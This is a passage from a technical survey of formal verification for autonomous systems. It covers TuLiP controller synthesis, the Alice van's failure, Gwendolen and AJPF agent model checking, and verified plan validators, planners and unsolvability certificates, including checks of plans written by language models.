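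TuLiP's remedy is to plan over a short distance, let the car drive part of it, and then plan again. Control engineers call this receding horizon. In the road example, each short plan has to bring the car two segments closer to the end. A plan could do this but leave the car unable to avoid the next obstacle. Each plan must therefore also preserve an invariant Φ, and a next plan must exist from every state that satisfies Φ. If Φ holds at the start and every plan brings the car closer to the end, the car eventually gets there.

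To find Φ, TuLiP starts with no restriction, finds the starting states from which some short plan is impossible, excludes them and repeats. This search was itself too large for the driving problem, so the researchers wrote Φ by hand, guided by TuLiP's partial results, and TuLiP then checked that the conditions held. The method can also fail on a problem that has a solution, because there may be no suitable Φ or division into short plans.

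On the straight road, synthesis took about 20 seconds and produced a planner with 2,845 states. In simulation, the car drove as close to the lane divider as it could. The specification did not require it to keep to the middle of its lane, and staying near the divider made it easier to swerve around an obstacle that appeared suddenly. Wongpiromsarn notes that preventing this would require another formula and a finer division of the road.

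### What went wrong with Alice

This research grew out of the failure of Alice, a self-driving Ford van that Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles in city traffic. At the qualifying event, Alice did reasonably well in two of the three test areas. The other required it to turn left repeatedly while merging with 10 to 12 cars driven by people. There it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, lurching forward and braking in the middle of an intersection, and almost caused a collision. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) report that the organisers disqualified it.

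Three components had interacted badly. The path planner commanded a sharp left turn from low speed. Another component limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the steering gear, so the van strayed from the path. The obstacle-avoidance system detected the deviation and braked. The planner then produced a new path with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

More than 300 miles of test driving and thousands of hours of simulation had not revealed the problem. The team had tested each component separately, against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others.

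*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, a later analysis by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, made those assumptions precise. It used invariants to prove a limit on how far the van strays from its path. The invariants bound the van's distance from the path, its angle to the path and its speed. The proof requires a long enough straight segment before each sharp turn, so that the van has time to settle onto its line. It also restricts when the van may brake. Tolerating larger deviations allows sharper turns, but then the van may brake only at higher speeds. Alice's developers hadn't worked out this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

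Wongpiromsarn reproduced the stuttering in simulation with paths that violated the condition on turns, while paths that met it gave a smooth turn. Wongpiromsarn concluded that the design was sound but some of its parameters were badly chosen. This part of the work was verification, and people had to find the invariants and prove them largely by hand. The effort this took was one reason to try synthesis.

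### A synthesised planner for city streets

The synthesis example has six two-lane roads and three intersections, divided into 282 cells. The car must repeatedly visit two marked cells, avoid collisions, keep right unless an obstacle blocks its lane, and enter an intersection only when it is clear. The assumptions include that obstacles never block a whole road or appear directly in front of the car, and that every intersection is clear infinitely often.

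Solving this as a single game could require a planner with about 10⁸⁷ states. Wongpiromsarn divided the job among three layers. A goal generator finds a route as a sequence of short stretches, a trajectory planner plays the game on the current stretch, and a continuous controller computes the actual motion. Each of the trajectory planner's strategies had fewer than 900 states and took about 1.5 seconds to compute on a laptop of the time.

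This is good evidence that the short-horizon method makes such problems manageable, but it doesn't show that synthesis would have prevented Alice's failure. The car was simulated, and its equations let it move in any direction at up to a fixed speed. The model had no steering, so the fault that stopped the real van could not occur. Ruling out that fault would require modelling the steering limit and the automatic braking, which would make the game much harder to solve.

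One of the simulations produced a fault similar to Alice's, in which one layer issued commands that the layer below couldn't carry out. When the synthesis ignored outside disturbances, such as a sideways push, the car overtook some obstacles and then failed to get back into its lane. The trajectory planner kept directing it back, and the controller kept computing commands that would have worked without the disturbance.

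### When the environment breaks its assumptions

A GR(1) specification requires nothing of the system once an assumption fails. Wongpiromsarn tested such a failure in simulation by blocking a road completely. The trajectory planner could no longer find the current situation in its strategy, so it reported a failure to the goal generator, which removed the blocked stretch from its map and chose another route. The car made a U-turn and finished its task. The guarantee doesn't cover this recovery, and Wongpiromsarn left the question of which faults the mechanism can handle to further research.

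Assumptions that contradict each other are worse because they may go unnoticed. If a user of the six-cell robot assumed both that the signal is always on and that it goes off infinitely often, the left side of the formula would always be false. The whole formula would then be true whatever the robot did, so the solver could return a planner that never moves the robot.

### When no planner exists

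Real requirements can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises leaving a metre of space when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a double white line. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, a driver needs a lane 4.6 metres wide to pass a badly parked car beside such a line while obeying both rules. In a narrower lane, a specification that includes both rules and requires the car to reach its destination is unrealizable unless it assumes that nobody parks there.

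For an unrealizable specification, TuLiP lists the starting states from which the environment can win whatever the controller does. The list can be very long, and it doesn't show which requirements make the specification unrealizable. An engineer can find them by removing requirements one at a time and running the solver again. For the robot that has to stay out of its home while the signal is on, the specification stays unrealizable when the parking lot requirement is dropped, but becomes realizable when either of the two requirements about home is dropped, so those two conflict.

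A single failed run is rarely a full explanation either, because the environment's winning moves may depend on what the robot does. The complete counterexample is a strategy for the environment, which in the six-cell game is to turn the signal on and leave it on.

### Writing the formulas

Synthesis moves the work from programming to specification, as Luckcuck points out, so a mistake in a formula carries over into the planner. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) can help by translating requirements that engineers write in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. A language model can draft formulas from unrestricted English, but it may translate a sentence incorrectly, and the solver detects only some of these errors.

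The sentence "go to the lot whenever the signal comes" should become G(park ⇒ F lot). If the translation leaves out the F, the robot must already be in the lot when the signal comes. It can't do that and also return home, so the solver reports that the specification is unrealizable, which gives the user a reason to recheck the formula. If the translation leaves out the G instead, the formula park ⇒ F lot applies only to the first moment of the run. The signal is off then, so the formula is true whatever the robot does later. The solver returns a planner without reporting an error, and that planner may ignore every signal.

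An error that makes a requirement too strict can therefore show up as unrealizability, but an error that weakens it usually goes unnoticed. Model checking the finished planner against the same formula would not catch the second kind of error, because the planner satisfies the formula. Someone has to compare the formula with the original sentence, or test the planner on a case where the right behaviour is obvious, such as sending the signal once and watching where the robot goes.

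## Programming a decision-maker that can be model-checked: Gwendolen and AJPF

Gwendolen is a programming language for the part of an autonomous system that makes the decisions a pilot or driver would otherwise make. Programmers write Gwendolen code by hand, whereas TuLiP computes its planner from a specification. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) then checks the finished program. Its proofs cover what the program decides given the information it has, and that information may be wrong.

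### Beliefs, goals and plans

Gwendolen follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues define beliefs as a program's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or incorrect. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. They call such a program a rational agent because it contains explicit reasons for its choices.

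In the systems that Dennis and colleagues built, a separate program turns each raw measurement, such as the fuel pressure in a thruster, into a belief, such as "thruster broken", so the agent doesn't read the measurements itself. Ordinary control software carries out the agent's actions.

A Gwendolen plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body.

A plan's trigger is usually a new goal or belief. The guard lists what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply, and the body lists the steps to take. In each cycle, the interpreter (the program that runs Gwendolen code) updates the beliefs from the sensors, selects a plan whose trigger matches and whose guard is true, and works through the steps in its body. For an "achievement goal", the interpreter keeps selecting plans until the agent acquires the matching belief.

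Suppose an unmanned aircraft must reach a destination and give way to aircraft converging from its right. Its sensors can supply three beliefs: "clear" (nothing is converging from the right), "low fuel" and "arrived". It starts with the achievement goal "arrived" and has four plans:

| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal "arrived" | believes "low fuel" | fly on |
| 2 | goal "arrived" | believes "clear" but not "low fuel" | fly on |
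| 3 | goal "arrived" | believes neither | turn right |
| 4 | belief "arrived" | none | land |

The programmer added plan 1 so that detours wouldn't use up the last of the fuel. In Gwendolen, plan 2 would look roughly like this:

+!arrived [achieve] : {B clear, ~B low_fuel} ← perf(fly_on)

An ordinary flight could go as follows:

| Cycle | Beliefs from the sensors | Plan selected | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
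| 1 | clear | 2 | fly on |
| 2 | none | 3 | turn right |
| 3 | clear | 2 | fly on |
| 4 | clear, arrived | 4 | land |

In the second cycle, another aircraft approaches from the right, so the agent loses the belief "clear" and gives way. In the fourth cycle, the agent drops its goal, which it has achieved, and the new belief triggers plan 4.

### Checking the program itself

AJPF runs the actual program. Most other model checkers work on a model of the program, so somebody has to make sure that the two match. AJPF builds on Java PathFinder, a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, so PathFinder can run it with the agent inside. When a run could continue in more than one way, PathFinder tries one continuation, then goes back and tries the others. It also skips states it has already visited, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains.

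During the check, a small test environment replaces the sensors and supplies beliefs at random. PathFinder explores every possible outcome of each random choice, so the check covers every combination of these beliefs. It doesn't require a model of the weather or the other aircraft. As a simplification, Dennis and colleagues let the incoming beliefs change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time.

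AJPF's specifications combine temporal logic with operators for the agent's internal state. B f means that the agent believes f, G f that it has the goal f, and A f that the latest action was the agent doing f. Because G now stands for a goal, □ means "always" here and ◇ means "eventually". A specification for the aircraft is

□¬B clear ⇒ □¬A fly_on.

In words, if the agent never believes that the right-hand side is clear, it never flies on.

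Three yes/no beliefs give eight combinations in each cycle. Four of them include "clear", and any run in which one of those occurs satisfies the formula automatically. The other four are:

| Beliefs | Plan | Action | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | turn right | yes |
| low fuel | 1 | fly on | no |
| arrived | 4 | land | yes |
| low fuel, arrived | 4 | land | yes |

The agent's choice depends only on its current beliefs and on whether it still has its goal, so these few cases cover flights of any length. The second row is a counterexample. A tester who tried low fuel with no traffic, and then traffic with a full tank, would have seen correct behaviour both times. Deleting plan 1 and the fuel conditions in plans 2 and 3 makes the property true. Whether an aircraft short of fuel should have priority instead is a question for validation.

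### Satellites, and the cost of running real code

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to satellites flying in formation. Each satellite moves to an assigned position, and if a thruster's fuel line breaks, the agent switches the thruster to its second line. The team had already tested the program in simulation and on laboratory hardware.

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, and if planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is keeping its position | 33 | 10 s |
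| The same if one thruster can fail but switching lines always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If any of three thrusters can fail and planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is keeping its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If the other satellites respond, the leader gets from a square formation to a line, as far as it believes | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

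AJPF therefore explored between about one and seven states per second. At the rate in the third row, Merz's lift with six floors would take 15 hours to check. The team wanted to extend the second result to all three thrusters, but the specification became too large to process in a reasonable time.

The check found faults that testing had missed. They arose when information changed quickly, for example when a thruster was reported broken again just after a repair, or when a new failure was reported after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. The team added plans for these cases.

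### Unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

An unmanned aircraft that relies entirely on a remote pilot can endanger others if it loses its radio link, as Webster, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. The aircraft therefore has to make some of the pilot's decisions itself, and a regulator will want evidence that those decisions follow the rules.

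Webster, Fisher and colleagues first modelled a basic control system and used SPIN to check it against a few of the Rules of the Air published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. They then wrote a more advanced version in Gwendolen and checked it against the same rules with AJPF. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* gives 23 properties based on the rules and combines formal verification with flight simulation.

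AJPF can show that the agent decides to turn right in every case where it should, and the simulator can show whether the aircraft then turns quickly enough in the simulated cases. The study presents this combination as a proof of concept, so much more work would be needed before an aircraft could be approved.

### Joining a platoon

In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once the gap exists. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand. The automatic speed control takes over next, and the automatic steering follows once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one in front.

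Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote each vehicle's decisions in Gwendolen. One of the properties they proved with AJPF is, in simplified form,

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) ⇒ □¬A change_lane.

AJPF verified that a vehicle that wants to join a platoon never starts a lane change if it never believes the leader has agreed. Such checks took around 12 hours for a single agent, so checking several vehicles together was not feasible. AJPF also has no clocks, although safety in a platoon depends on timing.

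The researchers therefore verified the whole platoon separately in Uppaal, replacing each agent with a timed automaton that reproduces only its messages and commands. Engineers supplied the durations, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. With a leader and three other vehicles, Uppaal checked each property in less than 3 seconds. It proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and that a vehicle receives an agreement only after the gap has opened. Together with the AJPF result, this means that no vehicle starts to change lane before there is room for it, provided it doesn't believe it has received an agreement that was never sent.

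Kamali and colleagues proved that the two tools' results can be combined in this way. AJPF lets messages arrive at any time or not at all, so its proof covers every timing that Uppaal considers. The theorem applies only if no requirement mixes time and belief. For example, "the manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the vehicle believes it has started" can be split between the tools, but not "within 5 seconds the vehicle believes it has started".

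The verification has two weak points. The team built the Uppaal model by hand, so it might not match the program. They reduced this risk by extracting properties from the model and checking them on the agent's code. More seriously, they had to leave out the procedures that keep the platoon safe during a short communication delay and dissolve it after a long one, because AJPF couldn't verify any property with them included. The proof therefore doesn't cover delayed communication, one of the situations in which a platoon is most likely to be in danger.

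### What the agent believes and what is true

Dennis and colleagues replace the conventional safety specification, that nothing bad ever happens, with a weaker one, that the agent never believes something bad is happening. They aim to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. If the example aircraft's detector fails and keeps reporting "clear", the agent flies into another aircraft's path even though the proof about its decisions is still correct.

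Their argument for accepting this starts from the fact that the agent replaces a human operator, so it is natural to ask whether it would make the same decisions as a competent person with the same information. Regulators already ask this about people. Fisher and colleagues compare certifying machines with certifying human professionals, and note that it can matter why a system acted. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in memory needs a different remedy from one that speeds because it calculated that speeding was the best way to avoid a crash. A BDI program records which of these reasons led to the action, but a neural network that maps pictures to steering commands doesn't.

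One objection is that most of the danger may come from perception. TaxiNet got the heading wrong in nearly half of the dark pictures, and an agent that relied on it could follow every rule and still leave the taxiway. The comparison with people doesn't answer this objection, because pilots have to pass eye tests as well as exams on the rules, and an AJPF proof can at most replace the exam.

Dennis and colleagues answer that each layer should have its own kind of evidence, with the assumptions between layers written down. They illustrate this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The team then added three assumptions:

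- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person doesn't move.

An automatic logic prover derived from these assumptions that the robot finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could always be somewhere the robot isn't looking.

The same approach can link a proof about an agent to a proof about physics. An earlier KeYmaera proof showed that a car will not hit the car in front if it accelerates only when a formula for the safe distance is satisfied. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that tries to reach the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If that belief is always correct, the agent meets the KeYmaera proof's condition.

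This answer identifies the gap but doesn't close it, since no real camera satisfies "exactly when". It would be more realistic to assume that the sensors are right 98% of the time, but Dennis and colleagues left theorems of that kind to future work. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes another partial remedy, in which the agent monitors its own sensors. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the agent can stop relying on it. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, for much the same reason that KeYmaera X's model monitors can miss a misplaced stopping point.

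### Later work

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that a large set of rules stays fairly readable but the proofs don't scale as well, so the agent should be as small as possible. In his group's designs, separate modules generate possible plans and the agent only chooses between them.

Other researchers have used different model checkers. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a description of the agent into a PRISM model, which the agent can also query while it runs to compare the likely consequences of its options. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) automatically translates programs in another agent language, vGOAL, into input for the model checkers NuSMV and Storm, and tests the translations on a logistics system with three mobile robots. Translation avoids the overhead of running an interpreter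 inside a Java checker, but the result then depends on the translation being correct.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about space to the platoon verification. Its model distinguishes the stretch of road a vehicle needs to operate safely from the stretch it claims before changing lane. The paper still described AJPF as resource-heavy and unable to handle timing.

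*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for high-level decisions partly because AJPF can check the code that will run. The check takes place before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what they asked for. One example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. This property covers only what the agent believes, so readers should also ask what evidence there is that the belief will be true.

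## Checking plans: VAL and the verified validators

A plan validator is a program that takes a planning model, a problem and a finished plan, and checks whether the plan reaches the goal. The plan may come from a planner, a person or a language model. AJPF's proofs about an agent that chooses between plans don't show that the plans themselves work, but a validator can check this, at least within the planning model.

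### Running a plan in the model

A validator represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and treats every other fact as false. Each action has preconditions, facts it deletes and facts it adds. If the preconditions hold in a state s, the next state is

(s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts.

As in the storeroom example, a plan is valid if every action can be executed in turn and the goal holds at the end.

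Suppose a robot with one hand must carry a ball from room A to room B. It has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick | robot in A, ball in A, hand empty | ball in A, hand empty | holding ball |
| move | robot in A | robot in A | robot in B |
| drop | robot in B, holding ball | holding ball | ball in B, hand empty |

The validator runs the plan "pick, move, drop" as follows:

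| After | State |
|---|---|
| start | robot in A, ball in A, hand empty |
| pick | robot in A, holding ball |
| move | robot in B, holding ball |
| drop | robot in B, ball in B, hand empty |

The ball is in B, so the plan is valid. Without "pick", the plan is "move, drop". The move succeeds, but the validator rejects "drop" because the robot isn't holding the ball. The validator could suggest making "holding ball" true before that step. Only "pick" adds this fact, and it must come before "move", because after that the robot and the ball are in different rooms.

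Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain describes actions as templates, such as moving from any room to any other, and each problem lists the objects that can fill those templates.

### VAL

Researchers at the University of Strathclyde wrote VAL for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They also wanted the tool to help people understand PDDL (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). Most people don't read a language's formal definition in detail, but they can test their understanding by giving VAL a plan and seeing whether the result is what they expected.

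By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, but it can also show how to satisfy the failed precondition. It lists every false part of a precondition whose parts are joined by "and", and offers a choice if they are joined by "or". VAL's page at King's College London gives the example of an action that requires either that Bob has a book and the book is open, or that the book isn't worth reading. Bob has the book and it is worth reading, but it is closed. VAL gives two options, making "book open" true or "worth reading" false, and someone has to choose the sensible one.

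Howey and colleagues designed this advice for a cycle in which a person writes a plan, VAL lists its flaws, and the person revises the plan. They used it to plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. The advice lists the facts that must change, but not the actions that would change them. If only one action can make a missing fact true, as with "pick", additional software can repair the plan automatically.

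Beagle 2's battery charged from solar power while other activities drained it, so VAL also had to handle quantities that change continuously. In PDDL, an action can set the rate at which a number changes. For example, a car's distance changes at a rate equal to its speed, and its speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration. If the car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, VAL calculates its speed after t seconds as 2t, and then its distance as t². Some of the equations in the battery model had no such simple solution, so the team solved them numerically.

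Some conditions must hold for the whole time an action runs. Suppose one of them is

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, for t between 0 and 3.

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is −1 at t = 1, so checking only the two end points would miss the violation. VAL has to find where the expression crosses zero, which is hard for complicated functions. It also has an option to assume that conditions too complex to check are true. A plan that passes with this option is valid only if those conditions hold.

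VAL can present its results as a formatted report with a step-by-step account, a chart of when each action runs, and graphs of the changing quantities. Later versions also support events that follow from earlier changes without being actions in the plan, such as a bath overflowing because someone left the tap running.

### Why timed plans are harder to check

Actions in a timed plan can overlap, so the validator can't just run them one after another. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use a standard example in which someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar. A match burns for 5 seconds and each repair takes 2 seconds. Each repair needs light throughout and occupies the person's only free hand.

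With one match and two fuses, the following plan is valid:

| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | the match lights |
| 0.5 | the first repair starts and occupies the hand |
| 2.5 | the first repair ends and frees the hand |
| 2.6 | the second repair starts |
| 4.6 | the second repair ends |
| 5 | the match goes out |

A validator sorts all the start and end times and updates the state at each one. At each time, it checks the preconditions of every action that starts or ends. It also checks that the conditions each running action requires still hold, which in this example means that there is still light. If the second repair started at 3.1 seconds, it would still be running when the match went out, so the validator would reject the plan.

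In PDDL, changes at the same moment must not interfere with each other. If the second repair starts at exactly 2.5 seconds, it requires a free hand just as the first repair frees it. Its success would depend on which change came first, so the plan is invalid.

It is less clear how far apart the two changes must be. By default, VAL treats times less than 0.01 seconds apart as simultaneous, but the user can choose another tolerance. If the second repair started at 2.505 seconds, VAL would reject the plan by default but accept it with a tolerance of 0.001 seconds. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) allow any gap greater than zero and calculate with exact fractions so that rounding can't close it. Their rule is simpler and doesn't depend on a setting. But a plan that relies on a gap of a few thousandths of a second may be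 useless to a real robot, so a tolerance still makes sense as a separate requirement.

Validators can also disagree about types. PDDL lets an object or an action's parameter have an "either" type. Suppose an action accepts "either a car or a van", and an object's type is "either a car or a boat". One validator might accept the object because it could be a car, while another might reject it because it could be a boat. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, chose the stricter reading, in which the action must accept every type the object might have. They did not support declaring a type as a subtype of an "either" type, because the meaning was unclear and existing validators seemed to interpret it in different ways.

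### Validators proved correct

VAL has to handle all these features quickly, and its optimised C++ code is hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. INVAL, Patrik Haslum's Common Lisp validator, follows the definition more closely but runs more slowly. Abdulaziz and Lammich wanted a validator that was both clear and fast. They wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, then wrote an efficient program and proved that it implements the definition.

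Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition of applying an action takes 3 lines, compared with 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL. The comparison is rough because the tools support different features, but a short definition is easier for a person to inspect. They also proved theorems that should hold if the definition is right. One is that a correctly typed plan never produces a state with undeclared facts or objects of the wrong type.

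The main theorem is that the program accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. It covers actions without durations, along with types, negation, "or" and equality, which is enough for the vast majority of competition problems. It doesn't cover the parser that reads the PDDL files, so if the parser dropped a "not", the program would check the plan against the wrong problem.

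Abdulaziz and Lammich compared the three validators on plans for past competition problems. VAL crashed on 111 of them. They also found errors on other problems:

- VAL can confuse two different facts. If an action requires P(OA, OB), VAL may accept P(O, AOB) instead. Both pairs of names run together as "OAOB", which may explain the mistake.
- VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan that contains an action without preconditions.
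- INVAL never finishes on some models with circular type declarations if its type checker is on.

The confusion between facts is the most serious error, because it can make VAL accept an invalid plan. None of the three errors had appeared on the competition problems, which researchers had used for years. This is good evidence that a standard set of test problems isn't enough to show that a validator is reliable.

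The verified validator is not much slower than VAL. In the Visitall domain, where all three tools accepted the same number of plans, the slowest check took the verified validator about 2.5 times as long as VAL. INVAL took 39 times as long as the verified validator. By comparison, Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than SPIN.

Abdulaziz and Koller extended the validator to actions with durations. The original definition of PDDL's timed plans adds a check halfway between neighbouring start and end times, to make sure that the conditions required by running actions still hold. But facts change only at the start and end times, so a check at any moment in between would give the same result. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a simpler definition without these checks and proved it equivalent to one that closely follows the original.

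The new validator gave the same verdict as VAL in every test on domains from the 2014 competition. It was consistently slower but never took more than a second. These tests don't show whether the two agree on plans with very small gaps. The new validator also doesn't cover continuously changing quantities, so a plan like Beagle 2's would still need VAL.

### Planners proved correct

A validator can confirm that a plan is valid but can't detect whether a planner missed one. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, therefore verified the main parts of a planner. The planner turns the question "is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a logical formula. A SAT solver then looks for true/false values that satisfy the formula.

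The formula has a variable for every fact at every moment and for every action at every step. The robot example has six facts and three actions, so for three steps it needs 6 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 33 variables. The formula requires that:

- the initial facts hold at the start and the goal holds at the end;
- if an action happens, its preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it;
- a fact changes only if some action changes it;
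- actions in the same step don't interfere.

For one or two steps the formula has no solution. For three steps the solver finds "pick, move, drop".

The SAT solver is unverified, but verified programs check its answers. If it finds a solution, one program confirms that the solution satisfies the formula and turns it into a plan. If it finds none, it outputs a certificate that another program checks. A bug in the solver can therefore stop the planner from answering but can't make it give a false answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier translation of the problem from PDDL, which another planner, Fast Downward, performs and nobody has verified.

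Abdulaziz and Kurz used their planner to test Madagascar, a well-established planner of the same type. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar wrongly reported that no plan existed within the given number of steps, because it had added constraints that ruled out valid plans. A validator couldn't have caught these errors, since Madagascar produced no plan to check.

The verified planner was less capable overall than Madagascar. With a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, the SAT solver Kissat settled about 8,000 of the verified planner's formulas and about 12,100 of Madagascar's. In the logistics domain, it found solutions for 358 of the verified planner's formulas and 986 of Madagascar's. The main problem was memory, because the verified program builds the whole formula before it outputs anything. Once a formula was ready, Kissat usually solved it faster than it solved Madagascar's version.

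Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues also provide verified planners for **Markov decision processes**, in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. A solution is a policy, which chooses an action for every state. Suppose the robot's grip succeeds four times out of five. Value iteration, a standard method, could estimate the average number of attempts needed by starting with V = 0 and repeatedly replacing V with 1 + 0.2V, which gives 1, 1.2, 1.24 and so on, approaching 1.25. A single successful run can't show that a policy is optimal, so a proof that the program computing it is correct is especially useful. The group verified value iteration and a related method, policy iteration, in 2023. In 2025 it verified an approximate method for larger problems, which describes states by separate variables instead of listing them all.

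### Proving that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan by running it, but a claim that no plan exists is harder to check because it covers every possible sequence of actions. The first competition for proving unsolvability had no tool to check such claims, so its organisers discouraged guessing with a rule that disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly called a problem unsolvable.

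Ruling out longer and longer plans can prove that a task is unsolvable, but this is impractical when the task has many facts. With six facts there are at most 2⁶ = 64 states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most 63 steps. If no plan with up to 63 steps exists, the task is unsolvable. With 100 facts, this simple limit is about 10³⁰ steps.

There is probably no method that always gives a short certificate that a planning problem is unsolvable. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. If every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that was quick to check, NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most researchers consider unlikely. Plans can also be exponentially long, but in practice they are usually short.

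Many problems do have short certificates. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) uses a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of the set. If such a set exists, the robot can never reach the goal. Invariants in KeYmaera X use the same idea.

Suppose the robot's model has no "pick" action. The set of all states in which

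the robot isn't holding the ball, and the ball isn't in B

is a certificate. The initial state belongs to it and no goal state does. Moving changes neither fact, and the robot can't drop a ball that it isn't holding. If the rooms also contained 20 lamps that the robot could switch on and off, there would be about 2 million reachable states, but the certificate would stay the same. A checker would only have to consider 42 actions: "move", "drop" and two for each lamp. The certificate would be correct even if someone had left out "pick" by mistake, an error in the planning model itself.

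Every unsolvable problem has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all reachable states always works. The difficulty is describing the set briefly. Eriksson and colleagues showed that for certain kinds of formula, checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate and the problem. They also showed how several common planning methods can produce certificates as they search. In their experiments, they judged the planner's extra work "tolerable" and the checking feasible, though it required a lot of computation.

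Timed problems need a different method. With three fuses and one match, the cellar problem has no solution, because the repairs take 6 seconds and the match lasts 5. Wang and Abdulaziz translate such problems into timed automata, with one automaton for each action and another for the goal. A clock starts when a repair begins, and the automaton lets the repair end only when the clock reads 2 seconds. TChecker, an existing model checker, then searches for a run that reaches the goal. If no such run exists, TChecker outputs a certificate, which a verified program checks.

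Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the automata that reaches the goal, so if no run reaches the goal, there is no valid plan. The automata may allow runs that don't correspond to valid plans, because they check certain numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action. This over-approximation can prevent a proof of unsolvability but can't produce a false one. The guarantee relies on unverified programs that read the PDDL file and fill in the action templates, and it assumes that no action overlaps with another copy of itself.

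In a revised version of the paper, Wang and Abdulaziz compare their method with unverified tools on 397 unsolvable problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. In 240 of these, robots with low batteries have to carry pallets.

| Tool | Pallet robots with low batteries (240) | Other problems (157) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuXmv | 112 | 34 | 146 |
| TAMER, better of two methods | 88 | 24 | 112 |
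| OPTIC | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Wang and Abdulaziz | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Uppaal | 54 | 12 | 66 |

The verified method is competitive with Uppaal but proves only about half as many problems unsolvable as nuXmv. It settled 3 of the 9 cellar problems, and no other tool settled more. A person can see at once that each match in these problems lasts for at most two repairs, but none of the tools uses the fact that the fuses are interchangeable.

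The revision also added support for numerical quantities. AI models, mainly versions of Claude, wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines of Isabelle code for this extension. As with Murray's certifier, the main remaining risk is a definition or theorem that doesn't express what its authors intended.

### Plans written by language models

Validators have become more useful now that language models write plans, because a fluent plan can easily contain an action whose preconditions don't hold. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new tasks based on the most recent planning competition and checked their plans with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 (68%), compared with 234 (65%) for the best classical planner. GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners, while the much older GPT-3.5 had solved none.

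The models performed worse when the researchers replaced all meaningful names in the tasks, such as "pick" and "ball", with arbitrary words. This suggests that the models rely partly on what the words mean, whereas a classical planner uses only the stated preconditions and effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless remained competitive with the strongest classical planners.

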